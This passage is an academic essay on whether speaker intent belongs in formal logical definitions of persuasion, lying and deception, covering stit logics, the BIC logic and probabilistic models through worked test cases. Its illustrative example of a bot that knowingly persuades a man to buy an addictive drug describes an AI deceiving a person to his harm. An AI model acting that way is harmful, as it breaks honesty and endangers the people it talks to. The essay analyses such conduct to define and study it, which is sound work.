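# Whether intent should figure in formal definitions of persuasion and deception

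## Speakers, hearers and the meanings of "intent"

To persuade or deceive someone is to affect what that person believes. Philosophers have written about how to define these acts since Augustine's treatises on lying, and more recently logicians, economists, biologists and AI researchers have produced definitions exact enough to prove theorems about. They have not agreed on what role the speaker's intent should play. Suppose two people say the same sentence to the same hearer, who ends up believing the same thing each time, but only one speaker meant to mislead. Should a definition treat the two acts differently?

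Some formal work includes intent and some leaves it out. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) builds a logic of belief, intention and communication and uses it to classify kinds of dishonesty. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) defines persuasion as knowingly bringing about a belief in another agent, and assumes nothing about the persuader's intention. The reason for leaving intent out is sometimes practical. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) notes that Pacchiardi and colleagues defined lying for language models without referring to intent because they considered intention to have no clear definition for such systems.

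### The dictionary definition and the traditional one

The Oxford English Dictionary defines "deceive" as "to cause to believe what is false". James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys objections to this definition, mainly that it is too broad. A white object that looks red in a certain light causes a false belief although nobody has done anything. People also cause false beliefs without noticing, which the definition counts as deception. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a Friday talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. In another, Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her.

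The traditional philosophical definition says that to deceive is to *intentionally* cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Mahon names Linsky, Barnes, Carson and Saul among the philosophers who think that nobody can deceive inadvertently or by mistake, and Chisholm and Feehan, Adler and Gert among those who think it possible. Philosophers who require intent tend to use "mislead" for the wider class that includes unintentional cases, so part of the disagreement is about vocabulary, and using separate words for the two classes would settle that part. It is harder to decide which class a theory of honesty should be about.

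Even philosophers who keep "intentionally" in their definitions of deception have had to amend the rest. In one example, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge happens to be dangerous. Carson's amended definition covers this case by requiring only that the deceiver *not believe* what he gets the other person to believe. Another amendment covers a speaker who sustains a false belief that the hearer would otherwise have given up. Mahon's own version requires the deceiver to work by producing evidence. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing in English vampires, Andrew has done something terrible to him but has not deceived him. Andrew does deceive Ben if he writes a book purporting to prove that the vampires exist and Ben is convinced by reading it.

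Chisholm and Feehan define deception more broadly. On their account, a person can deceive someone by making them lose a true belief or by leaving a false one uncorrected, and need not do so intentionally. Mahon disputes part of this. Someone who thinks Riga is the capital of Estonia is mistaken, but someone who has no belief about the capital is only ignorant, and keeping a person ignorant is arguably not deceiving them.

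Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, tested logicians' formulas against conditions taken from this philosophical work, and included the intention to deceive because most of the philosophers did. This is a reasonable way to test whether a formula matches the traditional concept, but agreement among most philosophers cannot settle whether a model of communicating agents needs that concept.

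### Belief, knowledge and success

All these definitions mention what the hearer believes, so a formal version needs a model of belief. The usual model goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book on the logic of knowledge and belief. In this model, an agent knows something when it is true in every situation her information leaves open.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, whose yard may or may not contain a hen and may or may not contain a dog, which makes four possible situations. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she can hear the hen, which never stops clucking. The dog never barks, so what she hears leaves two situations open, the hen alone and the hen with the dog. She knows that there is a hen because it is present in both, but she does not know whether there is a dog because it is present in only one.

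Belief works in the same way over a narrower range. In the model of Bonnet and colleagues, an agent regards some of the open situations as plausible, and she believes whatever is true in all of the plausible ones. Suppose Zoe's friend Brendan tells her that the dog is outside, and she trusts him. She now finds only the situation with both animals plausible, so she wrongly believes that there is a dog. Zoe can have a false belief because the real situation may not be among those she finds plausible, but she cannot know anything false, because her information always leaves the real situation open.

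Logicians write B_Zoe p for "Zoe believes that p", where p stands for any sentence. The operator B can be nested, so B_Brendan B_Zoe p means that Brendan believes that Zoe believes that p. The model idealises its agents by assuming that they believe every logical consequence of their beliefs.

We can now state most of the traditional definition of deceiving in formal terms: the hearer believes p, p is false, and the speaker believes that p is false. Formalizing "causes" requires additional tools for describing actions and their results, which logicians also have. Only "intentionally" remains. The story so far specifies everything about what Zoe came to believe, but not why Brendan spoke. He may have been joking, protecting the hen, or mistaking a sack for a dog.

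A definition of deception has more need of intent if it covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. "Deceive" is a verb of success, since nobody has deceived anybody unless a false belief results, but a person can lie without being believed. Heidenreich describes an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who happens to be a skilled carpenter. The carpenter sees through it, so the agent has lied without deceiving him. When deception succeeds, a definition can start from the false belief and work backwards to whoever produced it. When it fails, there is no false belief to start from, so the definition has to look to the speaker for an aim, or something that plays the same role, to distinguish attempted deception from an odd remark. Bonnet and colleagues define only successful deception, which makes it easier for them to do without intention.

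### Five things that do the work of "intent"

A formal definition needs a more precise notion of intent than the "meant to" of ordinary conversation, and researchers have used at least five different ones.

Many logicians, including Sakama and colleagues, take intention as basic. Their language has symbols for both "intends" and "believes", and the modeller specifies what each agent intends. Others require the speaker to act knowing that the hearer will come to believe p, whether or not the speaker wants this. Game theorists usually use preferences instead. They assign the speaker a value for each outcome and ask whether sending the message serves those values; Franke and van Rooij review such models in *Strategies of Persuasion, Manipulation and Propaganda*. Biologists and some philosophers look for a function, meaning that the behaviour persists, through natural selection or learning, because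 misleading others has brought benefits. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, argues for extending this approach to people. Ward and colleagues propose a counterfactual test of why the agent acted. Roughly, the test is whether the agent would still have taken the action if the result had been certain to come about anyway.

A counterfactual test of intent and a definition that rests on knowledge can give different answers about the same act. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would not have lit the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still have lit it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He acted to get the money, and the loss of the car is a foreseen side effect. In legal terms, Bob has *direct* intent as to the money. The broader notion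 of *indirect* intent includes the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends. A definition that rests on knowledge is close to this broader notion, while the counterfactual test identifies the narrower one.

Means count as intended, just as ends do. A swindler may want only his victim's savings, but he needs the victim to believe something false to get them, so he intends the false belief too.

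A false statement can also serve a speaker's preferences without the speaker intending to deceive. A shopkeeper might honestly misremember when a rival shop closes, tell a customer that it is already shut, and make the sale as a result. A game theorist would have to specify more about what the shopkeeper knew to distinguish him from a cheat in the model.

### Six test cases

The following cases are small, and each causes trouble for at least one way of defining persuasion or deception.

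1. **The nurse.** A nurse tells a patient a true diagnosis. She believes it, the patient comes to believe it, and she speaks in order to help, since treatment can start once the patient understands. Nobody would complain about her conduct. The difficulty is one of classification: truthful telling might need a definition of its own, or it might just be persuasion in which the content happens to be true and the speaker believes it.

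2. **The rival.** Someone who dislikes the patient gives the same diagnosis in the same words, hoping that it will hurt. The speaker's belief about the illness matches the nurse's, and so does the belief that the patient acquires. The two acts differ in what the speakers wanted to follow from that belief. A definition that separates them must therefore refer to purposes or preferences. If it leaves those out, any account of the rival's malice has to come from elsewhere in the theory.

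3. **The guide.** A guide tells a traveller that the station is to the left. She is sure of it, and she is wrong. The traveller now has a false belief, and the guide's words caused it. She even intended him to believe the very sentence that turned out to be false. What she did not intend was that he should believe something false. A definition that mentions intention has to state precisely what the speaker intends, or it will blur the two.

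4. **The teacher.** A teacher tells a class that plants make their own food from sunlight. She knows that a few parasitic plants do not, and she leaves them out because the lesson would sink under the exceptions. From experience she also knows that one pupil will conclude that every plant without exception feeds this way. She would be glad if he did not. His error stands to her lesson as Alice's car stands to Bob's fire, except that the lesson is a good thing to be doing and the other pupils benefit from it. The case turns on whether foreseeing a false belief is enough, or whether the speaker must also be aiming at it.

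5. **The car seller.** A man who has owned a car for a week tells a buyer, truthfully, that it has never broken down for him. The buyer takes him to be speaking from long experience and concludes that the car is reliable. No part of the statement is false, and the seller believes all of it. If he chose his words to produce that inference, they are a half-truth; philosophers also call this paltering. The false belief is about something he never said, so comparing his statement with the facts, or with his beliefs, will not reveal it. He may not even have a view on whether the car is reliable, in which case the belief he knows to be false concerns only how long he has been driving it. To complicate matters, a naive seller could say the same sentence with nothing in mind beyond answering the question.

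6. **The firefly.** Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly, and a receptive female on the ground flashes back. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, can imitate the reply. The male flies down to mate and the *Photuris* female eats him. It would be far-fetched to credit her with a plan to make him believe something, and it is doubtful whether a male firefly has beliefs in the sense that Zoe has them. Yet the imitation is no accident or error like the guide's, since it keeps happening and it brings in food. Biologists routinely call it deception. Anyone who follows them has to explain what separates the firefly from the guide without appealing to what either of them intended.

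## Persuasion as knowingly changing a belief

When Brendan told Zoe that the dog was outside, she trusted him and believed it. Did he persuade her? In the logic that Bonnet and colleagues published in 2021, the answer depends on what his remark guaranteed and on what he knew about its effect. It does not depend on why he spoke. Their definition fits on one line:

Persuades(i, j, φ) = K^post_i [i:dstit] X B_j φ

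Here i is the persuader, j is the hearer and φ is any sentence. The formula means that i knows, given what she has chosen to do, that she is deliberately seeing to it that j will believe φ at the next moment. It is easiest to read from right to left.

### The symbols one by one

As in the yard example, B_j φ means that j believes φ, which is to say that φ holds in every situation j finds plausible. The X in front of it stands for "next". Time in this logic runs in rounds, and every agent acts in each round, even if the action is "skip", which does nothing. X B_j φ means that j will believe φ after the current round.

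The logic also fixes how beliefs change between rounds. Every agent learns what everyone did and discards the situations in which they did something else. If that rules out every situation an agent found plausible, she treats all the remaining ones as plausible. Zoe comes to believe there is a dog because she already thought that Brendan would mention one only if it was there. The model doesn't distinguish speech from other actions, so he could persuade her equally well by reaching for the dog's lead. Tricks that depend on hiding an action, such as planting paw prints, are harder to describe, because Zoe would learn that Brendan had planted them. Mahon's surgeon has no obvious counterpart in the model, because his patient has nothing to infer the new belief from.

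The operator [i:dstit] comes from a family of logics of action whose name abbreviates "sees to it that". In the basic version, [i:cstit], an agent sees to it that φ if the action she chooses makes φ true whatever anyone else does in the same round. This is too generous, since on this reading everybody sees to it that two and two make four. The deliberative version therefore adds that φ was not inevitable. With □φ for "φ is true however things go from this moment", the definition is:

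[i:dstit] φ = [i:cstit] φ ∧ ¬□φ

Brendan meets the first condition if his remark ensures that Zoe will believe the dog exists, whatever she or anyone else does in the meantime. He meets the second if she might not have believed this had he acted differently.

Despite its name, the deliberative operator does not require deliberation. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) notes that the plain notion of seeing to it "ignores any mental attitudes", including awareness and purpose. In *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, Broersen (2009) gives the example of a man who sits down next to a stranger on a train, not knowing that he carries a dangerous disease. He sees to it that the stranger falls ill, and he could have sat elsewhere. To exclude such cases, Broersen puts a knowledge operator in front of the deliberative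 one.

Bonnet and colleagues do the same, but they distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Until Brendan decides to speak, he cannot know that Zoe will come to believe in the dog, because he may yet say nothing. K_i covers only what agent i knows whichever action she takes. Once Brendan has decided, he can know more. K^post_i φ means that i knows φ is true given the action she is actually choosing. Brendan still does not know what others are doing in the same round, so his remark has to work regardless of what they do.

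Since K^post applies to the whole deliberative clause, the persuader must know both that her action will work and that the hearer might otherwise not have had the belief. Broersen also considers a weaker requirement, under which the agent only has to think it possible that the result was not already settled. The definition covers maintaining a belief as well as creating one. If Zoe already believes in the dog but would begin to doubt without reassurance, Brendan persuades her by reassuring her.

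### From changed beliefs to changed choices

Bonnet and colleagues mainly wanted to explain how changing someone's beliefs changes what that person does. In *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, Lorini and Sartor (2014) proved that i can never see to it that j deliberately does something, so influence cannot be defined by nesting one of these operators inside the other. Suppose Brendan's action guarantees that Zoe will deliberately feed the dog in the next round. Then, once he has acted, she will feed it whatever else happens. But she feeds it deliberately only if it was still possible that she wouldn't, so the two requirements contradict each other.

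Lorini and Sartor avoid the problem by having the influencer guarantee only what the hearer will choose if she is rational. In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear lie on a table, and the second person to choose likes apples best and pears least. If the first person eats the apple, a rational second person will eat the banana. She could still take the pear, so her choice is free in the relevant sense, yet the first person has determined it. Lorini and Sartor place no condition on the influencer's mental state, so the first person may have no idea what the second likes.

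The 2021 definition keeps the rational choice and adds the influencer's knowledge:

Influences(i, j, φ) = K^post_i [i:dstit] X [j:rstit] φ

The new operator [j:rstit] φ means that if j chooses rationally, her choice guarantees φ. To define rationality, the model marks every possible future as good, neutral or bad for each agent. An optimist picks an action whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of any alternative. A pessimist compares the worst outcomes instead.

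A theorem connects persuasion with influence. Suppose i persuades j that action a may turn out well for her and that none of her other options will. Suppose also that i knows j will be able to do a and will choose as an optimist. Then i influences j to do a. The idea of the proof is that only one action now offers j a good outcome, so as an optimist she takes it, and i knew all this when she acted.

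However, one step in the proof needs an extra premise. The step moves from "i deliberately sees to it that j has this belief" to "i deliberately sees to it that j, if rational, makes this choice". Broersen observes of his own version of the operator that an agent who deliberately sees to something does not necessarily deliberately see to its consequences, because a consequence may have been inevitable even though the thing itself was not. For example, a seller may convince a customer that a drug is his one good option when the customer was going to buy it anyway, for want of anything better. The seller has then persuaded him without influencing him. The theorem holds if we add that j, choosing rationally, might have done something else.

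Bonnet and colleagues illustrate all this with a man called John, who has back pain and is looking at medical websites. A bot sends him a message offering, for a fair price, a drug that will remove all pain and that he can take for as long as he likes without becoming dependent. John buys it and starts taking it. The bot knows that the drug is addictive. (The paper describes words like "persuader" and "mental state" as shortcuts when the agent is artificial.)

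In the formal version, John believes that if the bot suggests the drug, he will be free of pain if and only if he takes it, and taking it will not make him addicted. He counts a future as good exactly when it contains neither pain nor addiction. The bot knows all this, and also that he will notice the suggestion, has the pills within reach and will choose as an optimist. It follows that John will believe taking the pills is his only good option, and will therefore take them. Because the bot knows this when it makes the suggestion, it both persuades and influences John. None of the premises concerns the bot's purpose or anyone's wish to sell pills.

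Later John's wife, Ann, finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet. She too influences John, because he can no longer take the pills, but she hasn't changed any of his beliefs. Bonnet and colleagues call this *regimentation*, which means influencing people by changing their options instead of their beliefs.

### Deception and its three forms

Deception, in this logic, is persuasion by someone who believes that the content will be false:

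Deceives(i, j, φ) = Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ B_i X ¬φ

A student deceives his professor, for example, by blaming his failure to study on family commitments he never had. Bonnet and colleagues call it smooth-talking when the speaker is only unsure whether φ is true, and they regard truthful telling as already covered by persuasion.

The definition gives the right result in some of the test cases. The guide who sends a traveller the wrong way believes what she tells him, so she persuades him but does not deceive him. The car seller is a harder case because everything he says is true, but φ can be something the buyer infers, such as "this man has owned the car for years". If the seller knows that the buyer will draw this conclusion and might not have drawn it otherwise, he deceives the buyer about it. A naive seller who says the same thing without foreseeing the inference does not.

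The definition does not require φ to be false. Suppose Michael believes a bridge is dangerous but persuades Gertrude that it is safe, and the bridge is in fact safe. Gertrude now has a true belief. Under the traditional definition, Michael has tried and failed to deceive her, but under this one he has succeeded because she believes him. Adding the condition X ¬φ to the formula gives the traditional result.

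Deception comes in three forms, which differ in what the deceiver thinks the belief will do to the hearer:

- **Malevolent:** i believes that if j comes to believe φ, things will be bad for j. A charlatan selling a miracle cure for baldness is an example, and so is the bot, since it knows that addiction will be bad for John.
- **Benevolent:** i believes that if j comes to believe φ, things will be good for j. In the authors' example, an atheist philosopher persuades people that moral behaviour will get them into heaven, so that they will behave well.
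- **Reckless:** i knows neither of these things. Here the example is a claim from the Brexit campaign about money for the National Health Service.

The formula for "malevolent" requires the speaker to expect harm, but not to feel ill will. A charlatan who is fond of his customers and sorry about their wasted money can still meet it. The formula also does not require the belief to *cause* the harm, because "good" and "bad" describe the hearer's whole future. Suppose a doctor tells a dying man that he will recover, and she thinks his future is bad whatever he believes. Then "if he believes this, his future is bad" is true in every situation she finds plausible, so her kind lie counts as malevolent. Harmless lies raise a different problem. A speaker who knows that the hearer's future will be neutral knows neither that it will be good nor that it will be bad, so she counts as reckless even though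 she has checked. Comparing the hearer's future with and without the belief, and adding a fourth form for neutral outcomes, would fix both problems. Neither change needs the concept of intention.

### "Knowingly" and "intentionally"

The paper introduces persuasion as "the intentional action of changing another agent's mental state". The next sentence describes the persuader as "knowingly" seeing to it that the other agent believes something, and the formula expresses this second description. The word "intentional" therefore has no counterpart in the logic, either here or in the definition of influence, which the paper introduces in the same way.

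Bonnet and colleagues cite the communication scholar O'Keefe for the intentional description, and he had a good reason for including intent. Worthington explains in *What is Persuasion?* that O'Keefe looked for features that typical cases of persuasion share and found five: a successful attempt to influence, an intention to persuade, some freedom on the hearer's part, communication, and a change in the hearer's mental state. Persuading implies success, since it makes sense to say "I tried to persuade her but failed" but not "I persuaded her but failed." Similarly, if I tell you that I persuaded Casey to take a course, you will assume that I meant to unless I say it was accidental. O'Keefe offered the five features as marks of clear cases and left room for borderline ones, so a definition that omits intent does not contradict him, though it does include cases that people would hesitate to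 call persuasion.

*On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, has a similar gap. They follow Augustine in describing a lie as something said with the intent to deceive, but then treat the speaker as an outside observer and remark that "we do not need to model the intention of the speaker".

Broersen quotes the grades of guilt in American criminal law, which rank acting *purposefully*, with the result as one's "conscious object", above acting *knowingly*, where one is certain that the result will follow. The lower grades are recklessness, negligence and strict liability, which applies whatever the agent's state of mind. He formalises knowing action as K_a [a xstit] φ, where xstit is his operator for seeing to something in the next round, and leaves purpose for future work because it would require goals and intentions. The 2021 definition of persuasion has the same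 structure and also describes knowing action.

This makes a difference in the fourth test case, where the teacher knows that her lesson will leave one pupil believing that every plant makes its own food. She believes this is false, and she knows that he might not have believed it if she had mentioned parasitic plants. She therefore counts as both persuading and deceiving him. If she knows that the mistake will leave his future neutral, she even counts as a reckless deceiver. She would not count as deceiving him if a classmate might bring up the exceptions during the lesson, because the lesson would then not guarantee his belief, but that possibility has no bearing on her honesty.

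If we accept this result and say that good teaching sometimes involves a little deception, the definition becomes awkward to use in a rule. In *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication*, Lorini (2024) proposes that a conversational agent should not deceive, meaning that it should not make someone believe a fact that it believes to be false. He recommends the 2021 logic as a good starting point for writing such rules. A tutoring program under this ban could not give the teacher's lesson to a class that included her pupil, unless it listed the exceptions.

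Two of the four authors, Leturc and Bonnet, had addressed this problem a year earlier in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (2020). They describe a man who deliberately crashes his car to collect the insurance, and someone dies in the crash. The death would not have happened if he had acted differently, so the deliberative operator implies that he deliberately brought it about. Leturc and Bonnet reject this and introduce an operator that is free of side effects. Their models give each agent a list of deliberate effects, which need not include the consequences of those effects. Persuading someone of φ then means bringing about the hearer's belief in φ as a deliberate effect, perhaps together with other effects. The teacher's list would contain the class's new understanding of how plants feed but not the pupil's mistake, so she would deceive nobody.

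This operator treats an effect as a set of possible situations, so it cannot distinguish two results that always occur together in the model. Unless the modeller includes a situation in which the pupil learns the lesson without overgeneralising, the pupil's mistake will be on the list after all. The modeller also writes the list, so the logic cannot help us find out whether the driver meant to kill. When Leturc and Bonnet joined Lorini and Sartor for the 2021 paper, the four put knowledge in front of the older deliberative operator. This excludes effects that the agent did not foresee, like the infection on the train, but it does not exclude foreseen side effects.

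The formula is also too narrow. Suppose a barrister sets out to convince a doubtful juror, thinks she has an even chance, and succeeds. All five of O'Keefe's features are present, but on the 2021 definition she did not persuade the juror, because she did not know that her speech would work. Even confidence would not have been enough, since she would have had to rule out failure in every situation that her information left open, not just the plausible ones. Together with the teacher, who knows what she will cause but does not intend it, this case shows that knowledge is not a weaker version of intention. Definitions based on the two cover sets of cases that only partly overlap.

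### Persuasion by degrees

Earlier logics of persuasion handle the barrister's case better, because they measure how far a belief moves. *Modeling persuasiveness*, by Budzynska, Kacprzak and Rembelski, treats persuasion as a change in the audience's uncertainty. This approach led to the operator M!^{d1,d2}_i α, which means that agent i considers d2 scenarios possible and α holds in d1 of them. A formula can then state how strongly a hearer may believe something after each step of an argument.

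*Changing Probabilistic Beliefs in Persuasion* (Budzyńska and Kacprzak, 2010) turns these counts into probabilities and adds trust. In the example, another John and another Ann share five numbered keys, two of which open a safe. John holds the right two, keys 3 and 5, but does not know it. There are ten possible pairs, so he gives his own pair a probability of 1/10. Ann knows which keys are right and wants to swap her key 2 for his key 3, so she falsely tells him that the safe needs one odd and one even key. Six of the ten pairs fit that description.

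The effect of Ann's lie depends on John's attitude to her. If he trusts her, his probability for "one odd, one even" rises from 6/10 to 1. If he is indifferent to her, it stays at 6/10. If he takes her for a habitual liar, it falls to 0. That leaves four pairs and raises the probability that he already holds the right keys to 1/4, so the lie has brought him closer to the truth.

These calculations use neither Ann's intention nor her knowledge, so the numbers would be the same if she were honestly mistaken. This suits Budzyńska and Kacprzak's purpose, which was to check which arguments work, and how well, in systems where programs bargain over resources. But the calculations do not distinguish a persuader from someone whose chance remark changes a listener's mind. *Logic for reasoning about components of persuasive actions* separately extends the scenario-counting logic by giving each persuasive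 action a content, a goal and a means, so that a formula can represent what the agent wants to achieve.

### Is knowledge easier to work with?

A defender of the 2021 definition can reply that knowledge is easier to handle than intention, both mathematically and in applications to machines. The mathematical advantage is real, because the usual idealisation that agents know every consequence of what they know gives the knowledge operator simple rules. An intention operator cannot follow the same rules, because every foreseen side effect would then count as intended. Bonnet and colleagues have a complete set of axioms for their logic and conjecture that a computer can decide whether any formula is satisfiable using a manageable amount of memory. They say that decidability is useful for dealing with artificial agents.

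Intention is harder to axiomatise, but it can be done. Leturc and Bonnet proved that the axioms for their side-effect-free operator are complete, and *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) presents a stit logic with separate operators for knowledge and intention. Mathematically, the 2021 paper could have required both knowledge and intention.

The argument about artificial agents is stronger. In principle, we can work out what an artificial agent knows by asking what is true in every situation compatible with its inputs. None of these logics has a comparable procedure for working out what it intends, so the modeller has to stipulate the agent's intentions. The counterfactual test of Ward and colleagues is one attempt to provide such a procedure.

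But the 2021 definition is rather demanding, because the persuader has to know what another agent is about to believe. Lorini argued in 2024 that systems like ChatGPT did not communicate knowingly or purposively, partly because they had no expectations about how their words would affect the other person's mind. If he was right about those systems, they did not persuade anyone under that definition, even when they convinced people.

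The 2021 definition's requirement that a persuader know it will succeed is a further difficulty for automated persuasion. A program that sends the same advertisement to a million people may know that about one in a hundred will believe it, but not which ones, so under this definition it persuades none of them. Bonnet and colleagues plan to extend their logic to graded beliefs, and a definition could then require a high enough probability of success instead of knowledge. A low threshold would count the barrister and the advertiser as persuaders, but it would also count the teacher as deceiving every pupil who seemed at all likely to misunderstand her.

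## Sincere speech, lies, bullshit and silence

The barrister who won over a doubtful juror did not know that her speech would work, but she was trying to convince him. Sakama and colleagues can represent the trying, because their logic has an operator for intention next to the ones for belief and communication. They call the logic BIC, after its three symbols:

- B_a σ means that agent a believes σ.
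- I_a σ means that a intends σ.
- C_ab σ means that a communicates σ to b.

Belief, intention and communication all work the way belief worked in the yard example. For each agent, the model specifies which situations fit what she believes, which fit what she intends, and which fit what she has communicated. She intends σ if σ holds in every situation in the second set. Communication includes gestures and pictures as well as speech, and the hearer receives a message the moment the speaker sends it. Unlike the 2021 logic of persuasion, which has rounds, BIC describes a single moment, so it can represent what a speaker wants the hearer to believe but not the hearer changing her mind.

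Agents in BIC also have complete insight into themselves. Anyone who intends or communicates something believes that she does. Therefore, nobody can lie without believing that she is lying.

### What a liar intends

Speech is sincere when the speaker believes what she communicates, and *intentionally* sincere when she also intends the hearer to believe it. A lie has the same form as intentionally sincere speech, except that the speaker believes the statement to be false:

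Sincere: C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ

Intentionally sincere: C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ

Lie: C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ

The guide who sends the traveller the wrong way is intentionally sincere, because she believes her own directions. The formula for lying does not require σ to be false, so a speaker who tells the truth by accident while trying to mislead has still lied.

One of Mahon's examples shows that the last clause is sometimes too strict. An FBI agent is working undercover in a criminal organisation. The crime boss has found this out, but the agent does not realise it. The boss tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. He cannot expect the agent to believe this, since the agent is an informant himself. What the boss wants is for the agent to think that *the boss* believes it. Sakama and colleagues therefore add a second kind of lie, in which the aim concerns the speaker's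 own belief:

Lie about one's own belief: C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b B_a σ

Under Mahon's broader definition, a liar may aim either to make the hearer believe the statement or to make him think the speaker believes it. In many ordinary lies the speaker has both aims, because the hearer will believe the statement only if he thinks the speaker does.

People also tell lies for the sake of some further conclusion. Sakama and colleagues write this as a lie on σ with an *objective* φ:

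I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a B_b (σ ⊃ φ) ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ C_ab σ

The speaker wants the hearer to believe φ and does not think he believes it yet. She thinks he accepts that if σ is true, so is φ. She communicates σ although she believes it is false. For example, a salesperson falsely claims that a product is high quality because she thinks the customer will buy it if it is.

This formula does not require the speaker to want the hearer to believe σ itself. Suppose a woman who gets a sales call says that she has something on the stove. She may not care whether the caller believes her, as long as he concludes that she can't talk. The formula also allows φ to be true. Perhaps she can't talk because a friend is crying in the next room, and the stove is quicker to mention. She then counts as lying even though the only belief she aims to produce is correct. So even within this logic, one kind of lie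 requires an intention, but not an intention to cause a false belief.

### Bullshit and withholding

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for statements made without concern for whether they are true. In BIC the speaker believes neither the statement nor its negation:

Bullshit: C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ

A financial consultant who charges by the hour advises a client to buy shares, with no idea whether this is a good strategy. He wants to seem expert and does not care whether the client believes the advice. A salesperson on commission who praises a product she knows nothing about does want the customer to believe her. Sakama and colleagues call her statement *intentional* bullshit and add the clause I_a B_b σ to its definition, meaning that speaker a intends hearer b to believe σ.

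Because agents have complete insight into their own beliefs, they cannot bullshit about them. If the consultant says "I believe that shares will rise", he knows that he has no such belief, and if he wants the client to think he has one, he is lying. Two pieces of bullshit can also combine into a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Suppose the consultant tells the client that one company's shares will outperform all others, and then says the same about a second company. He has no opinion about either claim, but he knows they cannot both be true.

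Withholding information involves no statement at all:

Withholding: ¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ

A job applicant with a criminal record keeps quiet about it so that the employer will not believe he has one. Someone who refuses to tell a burglar where the valuables are satisfies the same formula for withholding information, but has done nothing wrong. Carson considers withholding immoral when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide the information, but BIC has no symbols for any of these. Lying that σ always involves withholding ¬σ. Sakama and colleagues also define half-truths in BIC.

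### What deception adds

Apart from the requirement that the message arrive, whether someone has lied in BIC depends entirely on the speaker. The estate agent lies about the parquet whether or not his customer is a carpenter. Deceiving requires an effect on the hearer, and the three basic operators cannot describe one thing bringing about another. Sakama and colleagues sketch an extension with a causal arrow, where p ⇒ q means that q is a consequence of p, and p ⇒ q implies that both are true. Deception by lying is then:

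DecLie_ab(σ) = LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ

In deception by lying, a lies to b that σ, and b believes σ as a result. As with persuasion, the belief need not be new. The definitions of deception by intentional bullshit, by withholding and by half-truth follow the same pattern. The bullshit version covers Michael, who had no idea whether the bridge was safe but convinced Gertrude that it was.

Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing a *false* belief, but their formula does not require the belief to be false. The 2021 definition has the same gap, and adding ¬σ closes it in both.

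### Deleting the intention clause

We can now delete the intention clause from each definition and see what is left.

| Kind of speech | What remains | What it now covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally sincere | C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ | All sincere speech |
| Lie, of either kind | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ | Lies, jokes and fiction |
| Lie with an objective | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a B_b (σ ⊃ φ) | Believed falsehoods with any conclusion φ that the speaker thinks the hearer would draw from σ |
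| Bullshit | No change | Bullshit |
| Withholding | ¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ | Every believed truth left unsaid |

Removing the intention clause does the most damage to the definition of withholding. A woman who passes a stranger in the street without mentioning her shoe size would then be withholding it from him. Sakama and colleagues recommend that agents withhold as little as possible, which would become advice to say as much as possible. The teacher who doesn't mention parasitic plants isn't trying to keep her pupil from learning about them, so she isn't withholding anything in BIC, but she would be if the clause were removed. We could try to replace the clause with a duty to inform, as Carson's remarks suggest, but some cases would be classified differently. A doctor who forgets to pass on a test result would be withholding it under the duty to inform but not under the intention clause, because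 she isn't trying to keep the patient ignorant.

The loss is smaller for lying. An estate agent who jokes that a small flat costs a billion pounds communicates something he believes to be false, and so does a novelist, but neither wants to be believed. If the buyer misses the joke, the shortened formula for deception by lying counts the estate agent as a deceiver. The 2021 definition also omits intention, but it would count him as one only if he knew that the buyer would take him seriously.

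The two kinds of lie now also have the same formula, which is a small gain because the crime boss case no longer needs a separate definition.

Some logicians have used the short definition from the start. Caminada, who later co-wrote BIC, defined lying in 2009 as communicating what one believes to be false. He said that an intention to deceive could be added but that the simpler version was enough. Heidenreich rejects that definition because it mentions neither a hearer nor an intention.

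O'Neill's 2003 definition looks equally short, but its communication operator includes an intention. If a communicates σ to b, both believe that a intends b to think that a believes σ, so an obvious joke does not count as communicating σ. Heidenreich criticizes the definition because this intention concerns the speaker's belief instead of σ itself. The crime boss case suggests that this fault is minor, since his lie involves only the intention about the speaker's belief.

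BIC's communication operator also involves intention, since by one of its axioms anyone who communicates something intends to communicate it. The deletion test therefore removes the speaker's aims for the hearer's beliefs but leaves the intention to communicate.

### Announcements and their effects

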